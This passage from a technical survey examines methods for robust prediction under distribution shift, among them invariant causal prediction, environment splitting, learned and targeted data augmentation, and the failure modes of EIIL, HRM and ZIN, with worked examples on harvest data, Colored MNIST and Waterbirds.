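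*A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) describes the usual formal version of this idea, the structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some noise. In Cho's example, pushing a book harder changes where it ends up, but moving the book does not change the force of the push. An intervention replaces one function and leaves the others unchanged. The label's distribution given all its direct causes therefore stays the same under any intervention that doesn't act on the label itself, including interventions that nobody has observed yet.

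This gives causal discovery two advantages over the methods described so far. It offers a principled way to decide which relation should stay fixed, and the same graph shows which variables may be used to divide the data. Unlike EIIL, HRM and ZIN, its best-known method for this problem also guarantees that the probability of a false finding stays within a limit the user chooses.

### Testing every set of features

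That method is invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. It needs data with environment labels and works as follows:

1. Choose a set of features, starting with the empty set.
2. Test whether the label has the same distribution given those features in every environment, and reject the set if it does not.
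3. Repeat this for every other set.
4. Report the features that belong to all the accepted sets.

Suppose we want to predict the harvest Y from the rain R and the grain in storage G, all measured as deviations from their averages. The true process is Y = R + ε and G = Y + η, where ε and η are independent normal noise. In the baseline region, R, ε and η all have variance 1. Rain varies more in a second region (R has variance 3), and in a third, the grain in storage varies more for reasons unrelated to the harvest (η has variance 4). The table gives the best prediction of Y from each set of features, with the variance of the remaining error in brackets.

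| Features used | Baseline | Variable rain | Irregular storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2) | 0 (4) | 0 (2) |
| Rain | R (1) | R (1) | R (1) |
| Storage | 0.67G (0.67) | 0.80G (0.80) | 0.33G (1.33) |
| Rain and storage | 0.5R + 0.5G (0.5) | 0.5R + 0.5G (0.5) | 0.8R + 0.2G (0.8) |

If we compare the first two regions, rain alone and rain with storage both pass. The method takes the intersection of these two sets, so it correctly returns only rain. IRM's objective also rewards low error, so it would favor keeping both features here. In the third region, the resulting rule has an error variance of 1.25, compared with 1 for rain alone.

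IRM now has the advantage when we compare the baseline with the third region. Storage fails, both alone and with rain, so IRM would keep only rain. But the harvest has the same distribution in both regions, so the empty set passes too. No feature belongs to every accepted set, so invariant causal prediction returns no features. It also returns none when there is only one environment, because the empty set always passes when there is nothing to compare.

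With real data, the second step requires a statistical test. One version from Peters and colleagues fits a linear regression to the data outside an environment and checks whether its errors inside that environment are larger than chance would explain. A faster version fits one regression to all the data and compares the means and variances of the errors between environments. With p features there are 2ᵖ sets to test, so when p is large they first narrow down the features with an ordinary variable-selection method.

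### A guarantee against false causes

Write S* for the set of direct causes, Ŝ for the reported set, and α for the error rate of each test. The guarantee is

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof is that if the tests accept S*, the intersection contains only features in S*, and the tests wrongly reject S* with probability at most α. The number of other sets the method tests or wrongly accepts does not matter, because an extra accepted set can only remove features from the intersection.

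This explains why uninformative environments lead to an empty answer instead of a wrong one. When environments hardly differ, many sets pass and have little in common. Mixing several sources into one environment is also safe, because the label's relation to its causes is the same in every source and therefore in the mixture. At most, mixing may hide differences that would have helped rule out a set.

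Finding all the causes requires stronger conditions. Peters and colleagues prove that in linear models with normal noise, the method can identify every direct cause if, for each variable other than the label, an intervention on that variable alone changes its mean in at least one environment. A single additional environment can be enough if it changes the noise in all those variables at once. Interventions on an effect of the label only help to rule that effect out, as in the region with irregular storage.

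The main assumption is that no environment changes the label's own mechanism. If a new variety of wheat doubled the harvest for the same rain, even the correct set would fail. Peters and colleagues expect all sets to fail in many such cases, so the method again returns an empty answer. If the label's mechanism changes in at most V environments, the method can instead accept any set that is invariant across all but V environments. Hidden variables can also cause problems, although under further assumptions the reported features are still at least indirect causes.

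An empty answer is little help to someone who wants a robust predictor. It means only that the data do not establish any particular feature as a cause, not that the predictor should use no features.

### Which variables may split the data

If all the data come from one source, we could try to create environments by splitting them. Peters and colleagues allow a split on any variable U that the label does not affect, directly or indirectly. Given its direct causes, a variable in a structural causal model is independent of everything except its own effects. For any function h, therefore,

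P(Y | S*, h(U)) = P(Y | S*).

ZIN's first condition on auxiliary information is the same requirement. All the direct causes of the label must be among the measured features, including U itself if it influences the label directly. Something that happened before the label was determined is usually not an effect of it.

In the harvest data, we would break this rule by taking only the baseline region and splitting it by whether storage is above or below average. With average rain, the expected harvest is then 0.56 above its overall average in one half and 0.56 below it in the other, so rain fails the test. The empty set also fails. Storage passes, both alone and with rain, because the amount in storage already determines which half we are in. The intersection of the sets that pass is therefore storage, so the method reports an effect as a cause, and more data would make this error more likely.

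Splitting the same data by rain instead gives the correct answer for the same reason. The two cases mirror each other because the data fit either direction of the arrows. Cho notes more generally that reversing an arrow between two variables in a probabilistic graph need not change any probability. We know from outside the data that rain comes before the harvest, and that knowledge determines which split we may use. If we split by the harvest itself, every set fails.

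Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017) apply the same warning to clustering in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*. In their example, the label Y is pure noise and the only feature is X = sign(Y) + noise. Y has no causes, so the right answer is the empty set. But clustering by the sign of X produces two groups in which Y has different distributions, so the test rejects the empty set.

EIIL and HRM also use the label to construct their environments, so invariant causal prediction's guarantee doesn't cover them. They can still find useful environments, because the rule against using the label is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if Colored MNIST is split by whether colour agrees with the label, the relationship between shape and label still looks stable across the two groups. This split meets the label-balance criterion of Chen and colleagues, but real data isn't guaranteed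 to allow such a balance.

### Yeast genes and college degrees

Peters and colleagues compared invariant causal prediction with six alternatives in 100 simulated settings, each with 1,000 datasets. Their method kept the rate of false selections at or below the intended 5%, while every alternative had an error rate of 40% or more in some settings. However, invariant causal prediction often misses true causes. It was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which relies on non-normal noise.

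They then used measurements of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment was 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other was 1,479 strains, each missing a single gene. The second group also provided a way to check the answers, because deleting a real cause should change the activity of its target. To keep the check fair, the analysis left out the strains missing either the gene under examination or its target.

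The method reported eight pairs that could be checked, and six were correct. Guessing would be right about 9% of the time, and the best alternative had two correct pairs among its top eight. Six out of eight is a good result for biology, but Peters and colleagues had set the error rate to guarantee that the probability of even one false finding should be at most 1%. They think the data probably violate the assumptions of linearity and no important hidden variables, although the check itself may also misclassify a true pair. Accepting models that fit less well gave 21 pairs, of which nine were correct.

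Their second example shows how to choose a splitting variable. The data describe 4,739 American pupils by 13 attributes, and the label is whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived more than 10 miles from a four-year college, since the distance was fixed before anyone earned a degree. Of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed. Only two effects were clearly different from zero, a positive one for test scores and a negative one for having a father without a college degree.

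This split is valid only if distance does not directly affect whether a pupil gets a degree. Peters and colleagues assume this, but the assumption is questionable because pupils near a college can save money by living at home. They argue that such violations usually make the method miss true causes instead of selecting false ones. That may be true here, but nobody knows the causes of getting a degree well enough to check.

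### Time order in place of labels

For data recorded in sequence, Pfister and colleagues do without environment labels. They assume that the same linear equation produces the label throughout,

Yₜ = μ + Xₜβ + εₜ,

where Xₜ contains the direct causes at time t and the noise is normal with constant variance. The features may change in any way and at any time. In place of labels, the method needs the order of the observations and the assumption that the label's own equation never changes.

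For each set of features, the algorithm fits one regression to the whole series and scales the errors to a standard length. It then places cut points along the series and compares the errors between the resulting blocks of time, including whether any remaining dependence on the features differs between blocks. Ten cut points give 66 possible blocks, counting the whole series. The algorithm combines these comparisons into a single number, either their sum or their maximum, and uses simulated normal noise to determine how large that number would be by chance if the set were invariant. Finally, it again takes the intersection of the accepted sets.

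An alternative is to find the change points first and use the segments between them as environments. If the detection uses the features, it may use effects of the label and produce the false instability described above. If it uses only the label, it can miss changes. In one of their examples, a change in the label's two causes did not change the label's distribution. Comparing the segments detected from the label did not rule out a set of variables that lacked one of the causes (p = 0.55), but comparing many candidate blocks did (p = 0.039).

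In simulations with three hidden environments, the method lost little power when the change points were unknown. A single strong shock to one variable was enough to reveal a cause in a series of 200 observations. When Pfister and colleagues instead altered one value of the label, the method generally identified no causes.

Their application to real data is less convincing. They looked for causes of monthly changes in the euro-Swiss franc exchange rate from 1999 to 2017. Of nine candidates, the method selected Swiss GDP and the share of the Swiss central bank's assets invested in foreign currency. Two of the five tests lacked the power to detect this. Pfister and colleagues consider the result economically plausible and some support for the method. But they measured GDP in euros, converting at the monthly average exchange rate, so the exchange rate itself affected this supposed cause. The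 share of foreign-currency assets probably has a similar problem if the bank values them in francs.

### The index as a variable in the graph

Another approach, CD-NOD, adds a variable C to the causal graph as a stand-in for whatever made the distribution change (*Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, 2019). For a time series, C is the time index. When the data come from several domains, C is the domain index, so this version still needs environment labels.

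The algorithm first finds where the process changes by testing which variables depend on C given other variables. It then finds which variables are directly connected and in which direction. Finally, it can summarise how the changing parts vary. *Causal Discovery with General Non-Linear Relationships Using Non-Linear ICA* (2019) describes the two-variable version and notes that the tests do not require linear relations.

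We can apply this reasoning to the baseline region and the region with irregular storage, where invariant causal prediction found nothing. The harvest is independent of the region, but becomes dependent on it once we know the amount in storage. This happens when region and harvest both influence storage, so the arrow must run from harvest to storage. The method cannot determine the direction between rain and harvest, so it cannot establish rain as a cause. For a robust predictor, though, knowing that storage is an effect may be more useful.

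CD-NOD also allows the label's mechanism to change. If both a cause and the mechanism that produces its effect vary, the method looks for the causal direction in which the two changes are independent. It therefore assumes independent changes instead of a fixed label mechanism. This assumption is plausible for rainfall and seed quality, but less so if one event, such as a new farming policy, changes several mechanisms together. Once the label's mechanism has changed, knowing the right causes no longer ensures accurate predictions.

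*A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) reports that CD-NOD improved precision and the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true relations found. The method also detected how causal influences differed between states of brain function. These experiments measured whether CD-NOD found the right graph, not how well a predictor performs in a new environment.

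### A hidden state without an index

When the data contain neither an order nor an index, one can assume that an unrecorded state with a few possible values determines which of several equations produced each example. Statisticians call this model a switching regression. Expectation-maximisation can fit it, as in HRM's clustering.

This helps most when the environments are known but a hidden state also affects the label. Suppose some fields have unrecorded irrigation, which changes how the harvest depends on rain. If irrigation is more common in one region, the ordinary test rejects rain as a cause, even though the equations for irrigated and dry fields are the same everywhere. Fitting both equations in each region and comparing them across regions, while ignoring how many fields follow each one, would remove this false instability. Because irrigation is unrecorded, this requires assumptions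 about the number of states and the form of each equation.

Without known environments, the hidden states do not determine which variable is the cause. Pfister and colleagues give an example in which Y = X + ε for the first 100 observations and Y = −X + ε for the next 100, with X and ε both normal with variance 1. A single regression has a slope of about 0, and its errors look the same throughout. If the data are in time order, separate regressions reveal the change. If the data are shuffled, a switching regression can still recover two lines. But X = 0.5Y + noise and X = −0.5Y + noise, with a noise variance of 0.5, describe exactly the same data with cause and effect reversed. ZIN proves a similar impossibility result for pooled data in general.

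### Images and text

All these methods receive the candidate causes as separate columns. An original MNIST image has 784 pixels, which would give about 10²³⁶ sets to test. The result would mean little even with unlimited computing power, for the same reason HRM's mask fails on pixels. Cho stresses that people who do causal inference must justify which variables they include. With images, they have to construct those variables first.

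A neural network can supply features, but they may mix causes with effects. Suppose a network turned the harvest data into the sum R + G and the difference R − G. Given only the baseline region and the region with variable rain, the best prediction is half the sum in both, so the method would report the sum as a cause even though one of its two terms is grain in storage. With all three regions, no set of features passes the test, so the method reports no causes. The new features contain the same information as the table, but the guarantee is no longer useful because no subset of them corresponds to rain. IRM avoids testing sets of features, but it gives up the error guarantee.

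Direct causes may also be the wrong target. In the pneumonia example, the disease produces the shadows on the X-ray, so no feature of the image causes the label. The same is true of the words in a restaurant review if the reviewer chose a star rating first. Invariant causal prediction should then return the empty set, which would leave a classifier with no inputs. The classifier has to rely instead on effects that remain stable in practice, such as the shadows, and avoid unstable features, such as the metal token. A causal graph can still help here.

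The rule for choosing environments carries over more easily because it concerns how the data were collected rather than what the pixels mean. A photograph's camera and date are usually fixed before anyone labels it, so either is a reasonable candidate for a split. An annotator's identity is also metadata, but it directly influences the label if annotators apply different standards. Splitting by annotator would then make even the intended feature appear unstable.

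## Generating environments with learned transformations

Splitting photographs by camera or date helps only if the shortcut varies between cameras or dates. If every cow in a collection stands on grass, no split will contain a cow on a beach, and a model that relies on grass will make no mistakes from which we could detect this. But we can create the missing environment by editing the photographs, for example by cutting out a cow and pasting it onto sand.

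Editing has other advantages. The two versions of the photograph show the same cow with the same label, so a change in the model's prediction must come from the background or the editing. Editing can also supply unlimited images, even of rare combinations such as waterbirds on land. The impossibility theorem of Lin and colleagues doesn't apply, because it concerns algorithms that receive only pooled inputs and labels, and editing adds someone's outside knowledge that a new background leaves the label unchanged.

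### A learned distribution over edits

Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery (UAED), the method of Matymov and colleagues, starts from a family of transformations T_γ. The index γ might be an angle of rotation, or the strength of the correlation between colour and label. Each value of γ defines an environment e(γ), which is the training data after that transformation. A distribution Π_φ determines how often training uses each value. UAED learns the model's parameters θ and the distribution's parameters φ together:

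min over θ and φ of E_γ∼Π_φ [ R^e(γ)(θ) ] + η · P(θ; Π_φ) + β · KL(Π_φ ‖ Π₀).

The first term is the average loss over the generated environments. P is a penalty taken from an existing method. For adaptive IRM it is the squared gradient of IRMv1, averaged over γ, and for adaptive REx it is the variance of the loss across environments. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fixed prior Π₀, penalizes the distribution for moving away from that prior. Adaptive GroupDRO keeps the divergence term but replaces the other two with (1/λ) · log E_γ exp(λR^e(γ)), which gives more weight to environments with a high loss.

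At each step, the algorithm draws a few values of γ, updates φ with θ fixed, and then updates θ with φ fixed. Matymov and colleagues prove that the gradients shrink as these steps repeat. The search therefore approaches a point where small changes no longer help, but the model at that point may still rely on the shortcut.

The objective minimises over φ as well as θ, so it favours environments where the model does well. This conflicts with Matymov and colleagues' description of their learned distribution as seeking out hard cases, as EIIL does when it looks for environments that make a biased model look as bad as possible. On Colored MNIST, Π_φ could put all its weight on an environment where colour always matches the label. A model that used only colour would then have almost no loss and no IRM penalty, while a model that used shape would still be wrong a quarter of the time.

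Only the KL term prevents this solution. Suppose the prior is uniform over all strengths of the colour correlation, from always right to always wrong. Colour then agrees with the label half the time on average, so a distribution close to the prior makes colour nearly useless for predicting the label. But whoever chose that prior has already built in the information that colour is unreliable, which the model was supposed to learn.

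### What the bound covers

Matymov and colleagues also give a guarantee based on PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a distribution over models by their training error and their distance from a prior. For losses between 0 and 1, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

loss under G ≤ training loss under Π_φ + √[(KL(Q ‖ M) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n] + √(ρ/2).

G is any distribution of test environments with KL(G ‖ Π_φ) ≤ ρ, and n is the number of training examples. Q is the learned distribution over models and values of φ, and M is the corresponding prior. In words, a model that does well on average in the generated environments will also do well in the test environments if they occur in nearly the same proportions as the generated ones.

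The last term grows quickly. If Π_φ is uniform over five rotations and the test uses just one, the divergence is ln 5 = 1.61, and the bound adds 0.90 to a loss that cannot exceed 1. For continuous γ, UAED uses a beta distribution, which gives any single value a probability of zero. The divergence between a single test environment, like the one in Colored MNIST, and Π_φ is then infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee for that environment. The bound also doesn't cover environments that no transformation in the family can produce, such as photographs from a new kind of camera. Matymov and colleagues acknowledge that the connection to worst-case performance remains open.

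### The digit experiments

The main results compare existing methods on fixed environments with their adaptive versions. Accuracy is measured on the test environment of Colored MNIST, the worst rotation of Rotated MNIST and the worst group of Waterbirds.

| Dataset and method | What γ changes | Fixed environments | Learned distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, IRM | Strength of the colour correlation | 66.8% | 72.3% |
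| Rotated MNIST, IRM | Angle of rotation | 65.8% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO with a ResNet50 network | Not defined | 86.0% | 87.8% |

In the distribution UAED learned on Colored MNIST, colour agreed with the label only about 65% of the time on average, compared with 80% and 90% in the environments that ordinary IRM used. This made colour less reliable than shape, which agrees with the label 75% of the time. When the two conflict, shape is right in 62% of cases, so even a model that only minimises average error should follow shape. None of the ablations on this dataset removes the IRM penalty, so its contribution is unclear.

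In an ablation without the KL term for the prior, the distribution moved to environments where colour agreed with the label about 80% of the time, and test accuracy fell to 67.5%, close to that of ordinary IRM. This would be expected if the rest of the objective favours environments where the shortcut works.

The program that generates these environments has to recolour each image according to its label, so whoever writes it has already singled out colour. They could instead give every image a random colour and train by ERM, or remove colour altogether. Arjovsky and colleagues removed it for their greyscale oracle, which reached 73.0%, slightly more than adaptive IRM.

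Rotated MNIST uses the same two classes of digits at five angles from 0° to 180°. IRM was trained on 0° and 90° and failed on the other three. UAED learned a roughly uniform distribution over all five, so its training included the three rotations that IRM was only tested on. This difference in training data could account for the entire 28-point gain. Rotation also doesn't predict the label here, so there is no shortcut to discover.

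Even rotation preserves the label only for some tasks. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. Both belong to the class of digits from 5 to 9, so the label stays correct, but it would be wrong if the task were to name the digit.

### Background information on Waterbirds

The Waterbirds experiment could have been the most informative of the three, but Matymov and colleagues never define its transformation. They mention randomising the background as a common remedy in their abstract. In an appendix, they compare two families, named only "correlation strength" and "discrete groups", which reached 78.0% and 76.5% worst-group accuracy with the smaller ResNet18 network.

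Both names suggest that the method uses information about backgrounds. Changing how strongly birds and backgrounds correlate requires replacing the backgrounds or resampling images by background, and the usual Waterbirds groups also depend on the background. Matymov and colleagues report that adaptive GroupDRO concentrates on the "known minor groups", although they describe it as working without explicit group labels. They also use worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training, and calculating it requires background labels for those data.

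The gain is also uncertain. The 86.0% for GroupDRO comes from the paper by Sagawa and colleagues, so the two figures come from different training set-ups. When Matymov and colleagues ran both versions of GroupDRO themselves with ResNet18, each reached 78.0%. The adaptive versions of REx and CORAL improved on the originals by four and two points with that network, but their paper gives no measure of variation for any Waterbirds result.

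Matymov and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that someone must still specify the family of transformations. The two processes that Lin and colleagues constructed produce the same pooled data, but recolouring a digit preserves its label only if shape determines the label. If colour does, recolouring makes some labels wrong. A person who chooses recolouring has therefore already decided that colour is the spurious feature, and UAED can at most learn how often to recolour.

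### Edits designed from domain knowledge

In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) accept that the edits need prior knowledge and study which ones help. They point out that a feature can vary between domains and still be useful. In photographs from wildlife cameras, the number of trees behind an animal does not reliably predict its species at a new camera, but the habitat does, since wild African elephants are very unlikely to appear in Guatemala. A targeted augmentation randomises features like the number of trees and preserves features like habitat. For the wildlife data, Gao and colleagues paste each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that also recorded its species.

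They analyse this in a linear model. Let D be the number of training domains, p the number of features that vary between domains, and B the extra error of a model that ignores all p of them. Without augmentation, the expected extra error is at least

B · (1 − D/p)

whenever D is smaller than p, even with unlimited data from every domain. With few cameras, a model can recognise each one by incidental details and infer the habitat from those, which fails at a new camera. Their simulations use 505 such features, of which only five are useful. With 100 domains, the bound is 0.80B. Randomising all 505 features costs exactly B, however many domains there are. Randomising only the 500 useless ones leaves five to learn from, and the extra error then falls roughly in proportion to (log D)/D once D is large enough.

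Results on three real datasets support the argument. The scores below are for new cameras, hospitals or microphones. Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Task | Targeted edit | Best other method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species in wildlife photographs (macro F1) | Paste the animal onto backgrounds from cameras that recorded its species | 33.3% | 36.5% |
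| Tumours in tissue samples (accuracy) | Vary the colour of the stain | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Birds in sound recordings (macro F1) | Paste the call into recordings from the same region and vary the signal level | 31.8% | 37.8% |

The other methods included IRM and several more that received domain labels. On the wildlife photographs, most of these methods did worse than training without augmentation, and knowing what to edit helped more than knowing which camera took each picture.

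Augmentation helped even when the knowledge behind it was inexact. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera lowered the wildlife score from 36.5% to 34.7%, still above the 30.2% without augmentation. Ignoring the region of the bird recordings lowered the score from 37.8% to 33.7%, compared with 27.8% without augmentation. These cruder edits kept more than half of the gain, but someone still had to identify the background as the thing to change. The gains were smaller with CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions, at about one point for tumours and two for wildlife.

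A person can also specify the edit and estimate its frequency from data. *Connect Later* (2024) starts with a feature that differs between the training and target data, estimates how its values should change to match the target, and alters the training inputs accordingly. Like UAED, it separates the transformation from the distribution over it. But it fits the distribution to data from where the model will be used, which gives a clearer reason to prefer one distribution over another.

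### Learning the transformation itself

Gao et al. and Matymov et al. both suggest learning the transformations as future work. An earlier attempt is *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021), which trains an image-translation network on a mixture of images from several domains, without needing domain labels, and uses it to convert images from one domain to another. However, the network can only learn kinds of variation that occur in the training images, and the procedure doesn't ensure that a learned change preserves the features that determine the label.

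The accompanying theory assumes that a transformation of the inputs accounts for all differences between domains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates this assumption and notes that for many problems it may be impossible to derive a simple formula for the transformation.

Choosing transformations by how well they explain the training data doesn't solve the problem either. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025), earlier work by Matymov, Tran, Filippone and two others, uses this criterion to learn a distribution over augmentation settings. On the pooled images of Colored MNIST, colour is the best single predictor of the label. Random recolouring would remove this shortcut, but it would also make the labels harder to explain, so the criterion would tend to reject it.

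Recent image generators offer a much wider range of edits. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses one model to find the object in each image and another to paint four new backgrounds from written prompts such as "lake" or "forest". A network is first trained to represent all versions of an image similarly, and then trained with GroupDRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 91.6% for GroupDRO alone. Without the first training stage it was 89.6%, so adding edited images was not enough on its own. However, Yadav and colleagues chose to vary the background themselves, and they used group labels in both training and validation.

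*Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) replaces written descriptions of domains with learned prompts, so nobody has to name the styles. It learns prompts for each class, then prompts for new styles that differ from earlier ones while the generated images still match their class. The method still has to separate class from style, and a prompt for "cow" learned from photographs of cows on grass could include the grass. The circular dependency is more explicit in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026), which divides the features into invariant and domain-specific ones before it generates anything, then uses the domain-specific features to form environments.

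*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) is the most promising attempt to do without such a division. It clusters the images of each class by their CLIP features, teaches an image generator a new token for each cluster, and generates extra images mainly for the rare clusters. It also generates a balanced set of images for retraining the classifier's last layer. It uses no group labels in training or validation, and it reached 89.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 73.2% for ERM.

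Most of that gain seems to come from the retraining. The extra training images alone raised accuracy to 77.5%, while retraining alone raised it to between 84.1% and 88.6%, depending on the number of generated images. Images generated from the class name alone lowered accuracy to 70.5%, so the clusters matter.

SAGE relies on shortcuts being visible enough to shape the clusters, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some rare clusters may reflect pose or lighting instead. It also gives up the main advantage of editing, which is the ability to create combinations missing from the training set. On Waterbirds, two of the rare clusters they illustrate, with 25 training images each, show birds on unusual backgrounds. If the training set had no waterbirds on land, SAGE would have no such cluster to enlarge.

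## What happens when a method's assumption fails

SAGE can find a shortcut only if the shortcut shapes its clusters. Among the other methods that don't use environment labels, EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the shortcut, HRM needs a first clustering that picks up some of the shortcut's instability, and ZIN needs an auxiliary variable that meets two conditions. Lin and colleagues proved that any algorithm that receives only pooled data needs some such assumption. Anyone choosing a method therefore needs to know how often its assumption holds and how much accuracy the method loses when it doesn't.

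The experiments so far give little indication of how often a method's assumption fails, because researchers built or chose most of the benchmarks to make ERM fail. On such data, ERM has usually learned the shortcut, as EIIL requires. The effects of a failed assumption are easier to study, since researchers can break an assumption on purpose in artificial data.

### Lowering the label noise

In 2021, Creager and colleagues tested what happens when EIIL's assumption fails by changing how many labels they flipped in Colored MNIST. Flipping fewer than the usual 25% makes shape a more reliable predictor of the label, while colour still agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.

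| Labels flipped | More reliable feature in training | Result for EIIL |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20% | Colour, in both environments | Matches or beats IRM with environment labels |
| 10% to 20% | Colour in one environment, shape in the other | Worse than IRM, better than ERM |
| Less than 10% | Shape, in both environments | Fails, while ERM does well |

If only 5% of the labels are wrong, ERM learns shape, and its mistakes are mainly the images with flipped labels. EIIL splits the data by those mistakes, which makes colour look stable and shape look spurious, as in the earlier example. An invariant learner will then drop shape and keep colour, even though shape is the right feature and ERM had already learned it.

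Creager and colleagues also ran EIIL with a hand-coded reference model that used only colour, and EIIL then did well at every noise level. Only the reference model had changed, so EIIL's failure at low noise must have come from the ERM reference model learning shape.

Creager and colleagues found the same dependence in a regression task, where one set of features determined the label and the label influenced a second, spurious set. ERM relied on the spurious set here. With ERM as the reference model, EIIL's squared error in the coefficients of the causal features was 0.148, compared with 0.666 for IRM with the environments supplied. They then built reference models that mixed the two sets in fixed proportions. EIIL did well only when the mixture was weighted heavily towards the spurious features.

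### Colored MNIST in reverse

Lowering the noise changes the pooled data, so a user might notice that the labels had become easier to predict. In 2022, Lin and colleagues removed this clue with a dataset called MCOLOR. It follows the second of their two processes, where colour is the invariant feature and shape is the spurious one. Both processes give the same pooled distribution of shape, colour and label. In the test environment of each dataset, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

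| Method | Colored MNIST, test accuracy | MCOLOR, test accuracy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% | 47.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% | 47.7% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% | 42.5% |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% | 75.6% |

EIIL's training accuracy was 72.5% on the first dataset and 74.0% on the second, so it probably learned much the same shape-based model both times. Learning from Failure also uses a biased model's mistakes, but in these runs it stayed closer to ERM and did badly where EIIL did well. When Creager and colleagues ran Learning from Failure on Colored MNIST, it learned to predict the opposite of the label associated with the colour, so its results seem to depend heavily on the settings.

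Suppose we have this pooled dataset and don't know which process produced it. Choosing EIIL over ERM gains 52.7 points if colour is spurious and loses 62.3 points if it is invariant, so EIIL is the better choice only if we think the probability that colour is spurious is above roughly 54%. Most people would put that probability far higher for handwritten digits, but they would be using knowledge about digits that the algorithm doesn't have.

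Lin and colleagues designed MCOLOR as a counterexample, and few real tasks involve predicting the colour of a digit. The dataset therefore measures how much harm a wrong assumption can do, but not how often the assumption is wrong.

### A shortcut that weakens over time

The same paper includes a simulation of less extreme cases. An invariant feature agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the setting. A shortcut agrees with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and less often in the second. In the four test environments, the shortcut agrees with the label 99.9%, 80%, 20% and 10% of the time. The table gives the accuracy in the worst of these, with the settings ordered by how much stronger the shortcut is than the invariant feature.

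| Shortcut, average over both halves | Invariant feature | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with true environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 85% | 80% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 95% | 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| 95% | 80% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

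From the first row of the table to the last, EIIL improves and ERM gets worse. EIIL's worst accuracy is lower than ERM's only in the first row, where the invariant feature is stronger on average and the gap is 40 points. In the second row, where the two features are about equally strong, EIIL's worst accuracy is slightly higher than ERM's, but its mean accuracy over the four environments is 50.8%, against 68.7% for ERM. Lin and colleagues suggest that the reference model may have learned both features in the settings where EIIL did badly. The pattern fits this explanation and agrees with the label-noise experiment, which a different team ran.

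HRM scored about 50.0% in all six settings, and Lin and colleagues concluded that it had not learned a useful model. The score is not evidence of robustness, because random guessing would also give a worst accuracy of 50%, which is higher than ERM's in five of the six settings. It is unclear which of HRM's assumptions failed, if any. HRM did well on regression tasks in its inventors' simulations, so the poor result here could come from the switch to classification or from poorly chosen hyperparameters.

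ZIN came within 0.7 points of IRM everywhere, but Lin and colleagues, who proposed ZIN, gave it the time of each example, which determines the environment exactly in this simulation. The comparison with EIIL and HRM therefore mostly measures how much that extra information helps. ZIN's own assumptions can also fail, though the spatial simulation showed that an uninformative variable does little harm.

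Lin and colleagues also tested the methods on real house prices. They trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950, tested on houses built in the following 50 years, and normalised each price against other houses from the same year. They gave ZIN the year of construction and, since nobody knew the true environments, gave IRM five ten-year periods instead.

| Method | Training error | Mean test error | Worst test error |
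|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.114 | 0.476 | 0.670 |
| IRM with ten-year periods | 0.133 | 0.446 | 0.682 |
| EIIL | 0.684 | 0.963 | 1.391 |
| HRM | 0.347 | 0.462 | 0.572 |
| ZIN | 0.228 | 0.334 | 0.482 |

EIIL's test error was about twice ERM's. Its training error was six times ERM's, so here a user could have seen that something was wrong without test data. HRM did better than ERM, especially in the worst period.

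Lin and colleagues then added the year to the inputs of EIIL and HRM. This made EIIL worse. HRM's mean error fell from 0.462 to 0.422 while its worst error rose slightly, though they report that HRM got worse too. They give no measure of variation for this test. Because nobody knows which features of a house are spurious, the results also can't establish which assumption EIIL violated.

### Graphs made of two parts

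In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem for graphs, which are networks of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each graph in their artificial data joins two parts, one whose relation to the label is fixed and one whose relation to the label varies by environment.

Suppose the invariant part matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, while the spurious part matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In an equal mixture of the two environments, both parts match the label 80% of the time, so swapping their roles leaves the pooled data unchanged, as in the two-process example.

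To exclude such cases, Chen and colleagues assume that the same part is the stronger cue in every environment. They consider this realistic for molecules, where the stronger cue is unlikely to switch between a functional group and the scaffold (the molecule's core structure). They also assume that the environments vary enough to expose every spurious part. They say that their framework resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues.

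However, the two assumptions as stated don't exclude that counterexample. Colour is the stronger cue in every environment of both processes, and the spurious feature varies in both. We therefore can't tell whether a cue is the invariant one just because it is always stronger.

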